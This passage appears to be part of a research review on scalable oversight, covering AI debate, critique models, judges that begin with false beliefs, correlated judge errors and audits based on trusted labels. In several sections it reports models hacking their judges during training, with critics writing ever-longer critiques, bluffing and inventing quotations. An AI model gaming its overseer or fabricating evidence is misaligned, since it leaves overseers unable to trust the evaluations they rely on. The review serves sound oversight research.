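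Judge hacking may be so easy to learn because a judge's weaknesses are similar across all problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. That fits Yudkowsky's argument that regular errors are easy to find. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, a model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, but the gap in reward grew much less for a model rewarded by the judge.

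Debate may be more stable partly because it trained more slowly, which could have delayed judge hacking rather than prevented it. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. But the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the solver at about 40%, and accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. Slower training also doesn't obviously explain debate's higher peak accuracy.

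The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Late in training, the critic rarely confirmed a solution, although in most runs it was instructed to confirm correct ones.

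They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff and often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge, even though the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who also used a weaker judge but trained debaters on easier math problems. The solver's accuracy rose in that study, but judge hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, so Wells, Velja and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting it to short reasoning.

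Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. Even if the critic persuades the judge to reject most right answers, training still favors right answers as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often. False approvals are more dangerous because they can lead training to reward wrong answers as much as right ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues report that Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts, and found that critiques raised accuracy but that optimizing the critic added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn did no better than no critic.

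Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so debate mostly kept a fairly good judge from getting worse. These results don't show that debate can correct an overseer who is wrong from the start. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although a model trained just to tell right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so reasonably well. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.

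### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would need a set of hard tasks on which human overseers share a systematic mistake, researchers know the right answers, and the model already gives those answers before training. Each existing experiment lacks at least one of these conditions. Burns and colleagues mostly used small models' mistakes or artificial ones instead of human ones, Mallen and colleagues gave their models correct labels in another context, and the judges used by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues weren't usually wrong at the start.

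Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of suitable tasks. One is work that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't, with non-experts as the overseers. The other is research that finished after the model's training data ends, so the researchers know the results but the model wasn't trained on them.

The researchers could train students of several sizes on increasing numbers of the overseers' labels and score them only on the hard slice. They should also test separately whether each student can predict the overseers' verdicts. A student that predicts those verdicts well and still gives the right answers would be good evidence that training can correct systematic mistakes. Right answers from a student that can't predict the verdicts would be much weaker evidence, because it might start copying the mistakes once it learned to predict them.

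For reinforcement learning, the same overseers could judge answers with and without a critic. Giving the solver equal training in both conditions would separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

Comparing students of different sizes would probably be the most informative part. If human mistakes are like those of the small supervisors in Burns and colleagues' study, larger students should copy fewer of them. If they instead copy more, because they are better at predicting people, the problem will get worse as models improve.

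## Do overseers who start out wrong end up right?

If debate or a critique could correct the overseer's judgments before training, it would matter much less which mistakes a model copies. Researchers test this by asking judges a question with a known answer, showing them a debate and checking whether they pick the right side. In most of these experiments, the judges didn't know the answer at first. On the hard tasks this report covers, the overseer usually starts out believing a wrong answer, and few experiments have tested judges like that.

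### Judges who couldn't see the text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about a long text that the judges weren't allowed to read. Debaters who had read it argued for opposing answers and could quote from it. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, where they heard only one side.

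*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between AI models also helped judges who couldn't see the text. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often and the consultants were wrong half the time.

Hiding a text from a judge leaves the judge ignorant without creating a mistaken belief, which would be harder to correct. Suppose a debater produces a quotation that is four times as likely to exist if the debater's answer is right. A judge who started at 50% should now be 80% sure of that answer. A judge who gave it only a 10% chance should now give it 31%, and will still choose the other answer.

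Debate also looks less useful when the judge can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the text, so some of the earlier gain probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested AI judges on tasks where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics and programming. Carro and colleagues report that debate offered little benefit there over letting the judge answer alone, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

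### Judges who lack the expertise

On expert-level questions, a judge can read everything and still not understand it. Jiang and colleagues studied this case with AI judges that were weaker than the debating models. On every question the two models disagreed and one of them was right, so a judge who picked one of their answers at random would have scored 50%. After a standard debate, the judges' accuracy was 49.2%, so the arguments apparently didn't help them.

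Their alternative, disagreement resolution, lets the two models change their answers. Each reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the premise or step on which they differ), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. They continue until they agree or run out of turns, and then the judge decides. Accuracy rose to 62.1%.

The judges may not deserve much credit for that. If they nearly always accept an answer on which the models agree, then

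$$\text{accuracy} \approx P(\text{models agree on the right answer}) + q\,P(\text{models still disagree})$$

where $q$ is the judge's accuracy on the unresolved questions. Suppose the models agree on the right answer 45% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time and otherwise stay divided. A judge who tosses a coin over the divided cases will be right 62.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues themselves conclude that accuracy depends mainly on the models when they usually reach agreement.

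This could still be a good way to produce labels, since who did the work makes no difference to the student's training. But it relies on the models to look for the truth, which the researchers assume they do. They say a dishonest model would be as much of a problem here as in a debate. The method also can't help when both models start with the same wrong answer, because there is no disagreement to resolve.

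### People who began with a false belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studies mistaken judges, using 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, then judged each claim again after questioning either two AI debaters or one consultant. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

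The sceptics' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% in debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% in consultancy. The gap between those final scores wasn't statistically significant. At the start, the sceptics were right about as often as the mainstream group. They distrusted the scientific consensus in general but were still right about most particular claims, so the experiment didn't test an overseer who is usually wrong.

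Carro and colleagues came closer in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people haven't heard much about, such as laboratory nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then chose between two specific statements on the topic. The researchers wrote the false statement to fit the false general belief, so someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose it. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again.

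Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce a change that large about 3% of the time. Among the 80 people in consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The appendix splits both groups by their general belief.

| Procedure | General belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
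| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |

The top row is the best available evidence of how people do on a hard slice. These judges were wrong four times out of five at first. A debate more than doubled their accuracy, but they were still wrong more often than right, so a student that learned their most common answer would tend to learn the wrong one.

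The sample is also very small. Thirteen of the 45 people switched to the right answer and two switched away from it. In a single test, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the researchers ran many tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to 16%, so they treat the result as descriptive.

The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. Among people with false beliefs, those who read debates happened to start at 20.0% and those in consultancies at 37.5%, so the debate group had more room to improve. Across all participants, the final scores differ by nine percentage points, which chance could easily produce with groups of this size.

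Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. The 48 with a false general belief had been right 31% of the time on the first statement and were right 48% of the time on the second. This result wasn't significant either, but if it holds up, the debates changed what people believed about the topic as well as their answer to one question.

### Correction or confusion

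Judges whose accuracy starts far below 50% can improve without learning anything. Suppose a debate just confuses the judges, so half of them give up on their first answer and toss a coin. A group that was right 20% of the time would then be right 35% of the time, while a group that was right 80% of the time would drop to 65%.

To tell whether overseers are correcting their mistakes or are just confused, we can compare how often their wrong answers become right with how often their right answers become wrong. If they chose their final answers by coin toss, the two rates would be equal. We calculated the counts below from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report for all participants.

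| Procedure | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In debate, people changed wrong answers about three times as often as right ones, so debate did more than confuse them. In consultancy, they changed wrong and right answers at nearly equal rates, as we would expect if they were mostly following a consultant who is wrong half the time.

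Consultancy corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did. Debate did better overall because it rarely led people to abandon right answers. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. Among judges with mainstream views, debate corrected about 43% of wrong answers and consultancy 42%, but only 13% of right answers became wrong after debate, compared with 36% after consultancy.

That is bad news for hard slices, where there are few right answers to protect. If an overseer starts with accuracy $a$, and the procedure corrects a share $c$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones, then

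$$\text{accuracy afterwards} = a(1-s) + (1-a)c$$

On the subtle code-review questions, $a$ is 30%. Accuracy would rise to about 51% with the debate rates in the table, 56% with the rates for mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study, and 49% with the rates for people who held a false general belief (13 of 36 wrong answers corrected, 2 of 9 right answers spoiled). These estimates are close to 50% and fall on both sides of it, so it's unclear whether debate would make overseers right more often than wrong. Even 51% accuracy would be of little practical use, because a majority vote would need thousands of independent reviewers to become reliable.

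These rates may be too high for mistakes people feel sure about. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected 62% of wrong answers when the judge's initial confidence was below 40 on a 100-point scale, but only 33% when it was above 70. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people don't have strong opinions, and average confidence before their debates was only 58 out of 100. An experienced reviewer who thinks a buggy program is obviously fine may be much harder to persuade.

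An adviser who was usually right would probably correct overseers faster than a debate could. In the COVID-19 study, a consultant arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had disagreed, but a consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who had been right. Consultancy also made people more confident whether or not it helped them. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

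### AI judges with an assigned belief

Developers would often prefer AI judges, which are cheaper than people. Carro and colleagues tested several, but the models already had most of the facts, so the researchers created mistaken judges by telling the models in the prompt which general belief to hold.

Among judges based on Claude Sonnet 4 that were given a false belief, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% in debate and rose from 11% to 21% in consultancy. Consultancy isn't a remedy, though, because it also lowered the accuracy of judges given the true belief from 92% to 75%. It moved both groups toward chance, while debate moved each group further toward its assigned belief. Before the debates, the judges with a false belief had 26 right answers and 172 wrong ones. They lost 23 of the right answers and corrected only 13 of the wrong ones.

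A prompt may not create anything like a belief. The prompt used here told the model to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if it found strong enough reasons in the debate. A model that does worse after a debate may just be following the assigned perspective more closely. Other models behaved differently under the same instructions. When assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%, and GPT-5.2 went from 17% to 6%.

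Without an assigned belief, the Claude judges started at about 85% accuracy and still got worse, by six percentage points in debate and eight in consultancy. The drop in debate was too small to rule out chance. Debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks, which would explain why the AI judges in the 2024 study by Khan and Hughes improved and most of the judges in this one didn't.

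The COVID-19 study is more encouraging about AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave some AI judges detailed personas with human-like beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. But again, the AI judges may have already known many of the answers.

### Votes and discussions after a debate

Several judges might do better than one. After the debates, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident people more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

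Most of that gain came from the debates. In the experiments these groups were drawn from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so voting added only a few points. In the 36 groups where most members held a false general belief, the majority was right 19.4% of the time before debate and 41.7% after. As Condorcet's theorem implies, voting can't correct the errors of a group whose members are still mostly wrong.

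Some participants discussed the case in small groups after reading the debate. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A developer who used confidence to decide which judgments to trust would therefore do better to record it before any discussion. At that stage, confidence was quite informative. Judgments after a debate were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when confidence was at least 85, though only 28% of judgments were that confident.

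The AI panels somewhat support the argument that juries need members with different blind spots. Each panel had seven judges, with either four holding the true belief and three the false one, or the reverse. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels that mixed several models, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the improvement may not be due to the different models.

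### People who check an AI's answer

Overseers often know the AI's answer before they check it. This can cause confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge hard questions when they know that an AI's answers are usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

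Their first experiment gave 192 people four questions each and let them talk to a chatbot. The chatbot had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the chatbot's answer every time.

Half of the participants also read the chatbot's best argument for each of the two answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants were clearly more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had seen something similar with weak AI judges, though their judges also did worse when the AI was right. The opposing argument seems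 to matter most when deferring to the AI would lead to the wrong answer.

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers and gave them much more time. For each of 48 questions, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes on web research. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten other people who did web research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Two of those ten got about 90% and 88%, more than any of the 106 freelancers.

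On average, people were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. Offering some of them a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any one of the AI's claims. Quick searches may also be misleading on the questions that fool an AI. Either way, more time and effort made these overseers more confident in wrong answers, as we would expect from a systematic error.

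Recchia and colleagues also re-examined one of the field's early successes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question an unreliable chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone, and suggested that careful cross-examination had helped. In their data on exam questions, however, people who ended up right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who ended up wrong (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

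This fits a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise believe the chatbot. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and defers to a chatbot that is right on 60% of the others will score 72%, more than either would score alone. The evidence isn't conclusive, since harder questions may lead to longer conversations. If this explanation is right, the result won't carry over to hard slices, where people wrongly think they know the answer, and it will fade as models learn the facts that people used to contribute.

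In *Confirmation Bias*, the published version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say that their negative results cover only the simple methods they tried and provide little evidence about better ones.

### Debaters who use rhetoric

A debater can win by style, even though debate is supposed to protect judges from one-sided persuasion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about four detective stories with the help of AI models. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick. It returned to information from early in the debate, slipped in logical fallacies, used technical jargon or spoke for longer.

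Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single trick had a significant effect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way, so a typical trick may have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to win over human judges, and training could produce tricks that work better.

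An honest debater can use jargon as easily as a dishonest one, so the effects might cancel out. Rhetoric lowers accuracy only if it helps the false side more. This experiment can't show whether training would give the false side that advantage, because the researchers assigned the tricks to each side equally often.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The second pair of stories might just have been harder.

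The 88 judges who could say which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited motive or opportunity. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help, but perhaps the judges who did so were already better at the task.

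### Critiques of subtle bugs

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, found that AI-written critiques helped people notice more flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to criticize. McAleese and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to code, where a critique takes fewer resources than a full debate. When contractors checked supposedly flawless ChatGPT answers, those who could read a critique found serious problems four times as often as those working alone.

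An experiment on a hard slice has to count both the real flaws people miss and the false ones they report, because critics sometimes invent problems. The subtle questions in the code-review example include odd-looking lines that are in fact fine. A critic that objected to everything would help reviewers catch every real bug, but it would also confirm their mistakes about those lines.

Elasky and colleagues did so with AI judges. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, assessed whether the solution was right and explained why. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison runs, the model that wrote the solution defended it and there was no critic. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones.

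| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |

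In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected almost no additional correct ones. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training, where false approvals do the most harm.

The judges for the logic puzzles failed most of the puzzles themselves, but a judge that can't solve a puzzle may still be able to check a proposed solution against the examples. Their failures therefore don't show that they were usually wrong as overseers. Like the people who couldn't see the text, they lacked an answer but didn't necessarily hold a wrong one.

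The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked its objections. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was only about as good as the judge. Those judges also checked solutions much less often after receiving a critique, and tended to summarize the objection instead of testing it. Since both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

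Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening verdict did as well as judges who read the full debate. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit during training from letting the solver reply to the critic, except when they had weakened the judge.

For human reviewers, the second condition may be harder to meet. A reviewer who has already decided that a program is fine has to take an objection seriously enough to test it, but people in the confirmation-bias experiments mostly became surer of the answer they had seen. A concrete objection, such as an input on which the program fails, probably has the best chance of being tested, because the reviewer can run the program on it.

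To find out in advance whether a critic is better than the judge, a developer needs problems with known answers. Automated tests can supply the answers for ordinary programming problems, but the bugs that matter most here are often ones that tests miss too.

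## Can the overseer's errors be located, and what do a few trusted labels buy?

Suppose a developer can pay an expert to relabel 100 of the 1,000 code-review questions. The expert will correct about 12 wrong labels if the developer picks the questions at random, but 70 if the developer can identify the subtle ones and picks those. Identifying the subtle questions also helps a developer who would rather leave them unlabelled, or who wants to hold debates only where reviewers need them.

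### Disagreement and low confidence

The easiest way for a developer to look for the overseer's errors is to have several judges label each case and look more closely wherever they disagree. This finds mistakes that vary from judge to judge but misses the ones they share. Under the fixed reading of "30% correct", the judges share every mistake on the subtle questions.

AI judges share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three frontier models from different companies choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation and an error rate of 8%, a second judge will be wrong about 60% of the time when the first is wrong. Two wrong judges always agree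 when there are only two options, so comparing their choices would reveal only about 40% of the first judge's mistakes.

Using judges from different companies may not help much. Although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared substantially more errors, the average correlation in Hossain and colleagues' data was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model, but those small models were right just 66% of the time, so most of their disagreements with a frontier judge would come from their own mistakes.

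Low confidence has the same weakness, because people and models can be confident about a shared mistake. For example, of the 84 most confident errors made by one classifier in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, 73 matched the median verdict of three language models.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested using a weak supervisor's confidence to choose training data. The supervisor solved only 6.9% of chess puzzles. Training on its most confident answers helped some students, but the largest student scored 37.5% with those answers and 38.1% with randomly chosen ones.

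Statistics that measure a judge's consistency can improve because of its errors. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), errors that cluster together can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability. In one of its examples, five of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of a judge's 85 errors. Finding such a cluster would be useful to a developer, but this one was found by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct answers.

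### Difficulty and a stronger model's objections

Flawed work becomes more common as questions get harder. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often solutions reach the right answer by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. The rate rose from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

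Setting aside the hardest questions would therefore avoid many bad labels but also lose good ones, since overseers are right about many hard questions. And a misleading question may not look hard, since a reviewer who passes a subtle bug probably thought the program was easy to check. Difficulty doesn't explain the errors that AI judges share, either. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard smaller models found each item, the average correlation between frontier judges went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Goel and colleagues found that models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

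Disagreement between the overseer and a stronger model is a better signal, and benchmark audits show how well it can work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports on an audit of the 27.6% of programming problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. According to Tech Jack Solutions, an AI-assisted review by Epoch AI found serious errors in about 42% of the original problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark written by experts.

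In the code-review example, suppose a model is right on 98% of the routine questions and 80% of the subtle ones, and its errors are independent of the reviewers'. If we flag every question where it disagrees with them, we flag about 61 routine questions and 62 subtle ones. Half of the flagged questions are then subtle, compared with a tenth of the whole set. But if the model repeats 60% of the reviewers' mistakes on subtle questions, it will flag only 28 of the 70 wrong labels there instead of 56. A model that has already trained on the reviewers' labels may flag hardly any. Similarly, OpenAI's audit covered problems that models often failed, so it could easily miss a test that wrongly accepts a program models tend to write.

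A developer can also ask an AI judge to look for flaws directly. Ren and colleagues built a panel of AI judges for this and compared it with experts in each field. The panel found 61% of the solutions that experts had confirmed were flawed (76% in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry). It may have missed some of the others because the problems were too hard for the judges.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), a small study of four programming tasks, fits that explanation. It found that a judge's reliability depended on whether it could solve the task itself, and that a larger model wasn't always the better judge. A developer can easily test a judge beforehand by giving it some tasks with known answers. Judges tend to err on the lenient side. In *SLMJury*, the three best judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. So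 an AI judge's approval is weak evidence that work is sound if the judge couldn't have done the work itself.

### Where trusted labels come from

All these signals can only suggest where the overseer's errors are. A developer needs trusted labels to confirm the errors, and each source of those labels can fail in a different way.

Experts who take their time are the most general source of trusted labels. Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs classify 300 solutions, with one expert labeling each solution and then rechecking the labels. A second look by the same person catches slips but probably not misconceptions. Careful expert labeling is also far slower than ordinary labeling. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes to compare two responses, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

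Later outcomes can settle some questions without an expert. For example, if a program crashes in use, it had a bug. But overseers have to wait for this evidence, and a program that hasn't crashed may just not have received the input that breaks it. A good outcome also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, as the solutions with invalid shortcuts illustrate.

Automated tests return a result within seconds, but any mistake in them recurs on every run. The tests in OpenAI's audit rejected correct programs, and other tests accept wrong ones. A test is therefore another overseer with systematic errors, and its labels can be trusted only after somebody has checked what it tests.

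Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, are the strictest source of trusted labels. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that uses a checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat. Formal versions of 50 of the problems already existed, and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch AI warns that those 18 may contain errors and is looking for experts to review them. The checker certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they intended. For example, the statement that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order is also true of a program that always returns an empty list. Reading a short statement is much easier than reading a long proof, but a reviewer who doesn't think of the empty list will approve that statement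 every time.

Planting flaws avoids the need for an expert, although it's hard to make them natural. Leike suggests training models to introduce flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. That would at least test the overseer on something harder than a typical planted bug.

### An audit with 38 labels

Suppose the developer has a large collection of subtle programs, say 10,000, and suspects that reviewers are usually wrong about them. The developer draws $n$ programs at random, gets trusted labels for them and counts how often the reviewers were right. If the reviewers' true accuracy is $a$ and their accuracy in the sample is $\hat a$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample makes them look much worse than they are:

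$$P(\hat a \le a - t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

To tell 30% accuracy from 50%, the developer sets $t$ to 0.2. The right-hand side falls to 5% when $n = \ln 20/(2 \times 0.2^2) = 37.4$, so 38 trusted labels are enough, even for a million programs. If the reviewers match 11 or fewer of the 38 labels, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the reviewers are right less than half the time.

However, reviewers who are right exactly 30% of the time will average 11.4 matches, so about half of all such audits will be inconclusive. To reduce that risk to 5% as well, the developer needs about 150 labels by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 70 by an exact calculation for yes/no outcomes. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 45% versus 50%, requires at least 600 labels by the same inequality.

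These numbers apply only if the developer can recognize the slice. If one program in ten is subtle and the developer can't tell which, they need about 380 trusted labels to get 38 from the slice.

The developer also has to define the slice without looking at the labels. The model and the reviewers disagreed on 61 routine questions, and the reviewers were wrong on 44 of them. Reviewers are right on 95% of routine questions overall, but an audit of only these 61 would put their accuracy at about 28%, because choosing questions by disagreement favors those the reviewers got wrong. A developer can use disagreements to form a suspicion, such as "reviewers misread this library", but then has to test it by auditing a fresh random sample of programs that use the library.

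Testing many suspicions causes a similar problem. If a developer audits 20 innocent groups of programs and accepts a 5% risk of condemning each one, the chance of condemning at least one can reach 64%. Dividing the accepted risk by 20 solves this but raises the required sample from 38 to 75 labels per group. Uzunoğlu and colleagues face the same problem when they use a small trusted sample to decide which weak labels to keep. They compare many cut-offs but apply a bound that is valid only for a cut-off chosen in advance, and they leave the correction to an appendix.

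### When an audit justifies reversing labels

If reviewers fail the audit on yes/no questions, the opposite of their verdict is usually right, at least for programs like those in the audit. With four options, the right answer may still be the one reviewers choose most often even if they fail the audit, and rejecting their choice would leave three candidates.

Even for yes/no questions, reversal is safe only if the pattern of errors is stable. Suppose 70% of the audited programs have bugs and the reviewers pass every program. Their verdicts are right 30% of the time, and reversing them raises that to 70%. If the model then learns to write better code and only 30% of its programs have bugs, the reversed verdicts are right 30% of the time and the original ones 70%. Reversal worked at first only because most programs had bugs, since the verdicts never contained any information about which ones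 did.

To notice this, the developer has to measure how often reviewers miss bugs and how often they report bugs that don't exist, instead of only counting correct verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates for AI judges from a small trusted sample and uses them in a statistical test with a known risk of false alarms. A developer who did the same for reviewers could reverse their labels with more confidence if the two error rates added up to well over one.

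Correcting a presumed bias without any trusted labels is riskier still. AI judges often prefer longer answers, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing the effect of length helped on one dataset where length was irrelevant to quality. But on a set of summaries where people also preferred the longer ones, the same correction lowered the share of the best summaries that the method identified from 0.52 to 0.43.

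The overseer's errors are especially unlikely to stay stable during reinforcement learning, because the cases it judges come from the model being trained. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-estimates the labeler's bias at every step, using trusted labels for the model's latest answers. In Wang's experiments on judge hacking, judges accepted more and more wrong answers as training went on, so an audit at the start would soon have been out of date.

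### Many poor labels or a few good ones

Developers with a fixed budget have to trade off the quantity of labels against their quality. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on yes/no language tasks. They assumed that correct labels cost $1 each and labels from a much smaller model cost $0.10. The table shows the best mix they found for several budgets.

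| Budget | Share of labels from the small model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A developer with a small budget can't afford enough correct labels to teach the task, and does better buying cheap ones. When the budget is large, cheap labels add nothing. For budgets in between, training on many cheap labels first and then on some correct ones works best. Larger models seemed to need fewer correct labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions with as few as ten correct labels.

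The small model's labels were usually right, so on average each one improved the student. On a hard slice, the average cheap label makes the student worse, so a developer shouldn't use it even if it's free. Mallen and Belrose also tried training the student on cheap labels, then buying correct labels for the cases where it was least confident. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% on a budget of $257 but made no difference at larger budgets. Choosing cases this way could easily miss a hard slice, because a student that has learned the reviewers' mistakes will make them confidently.

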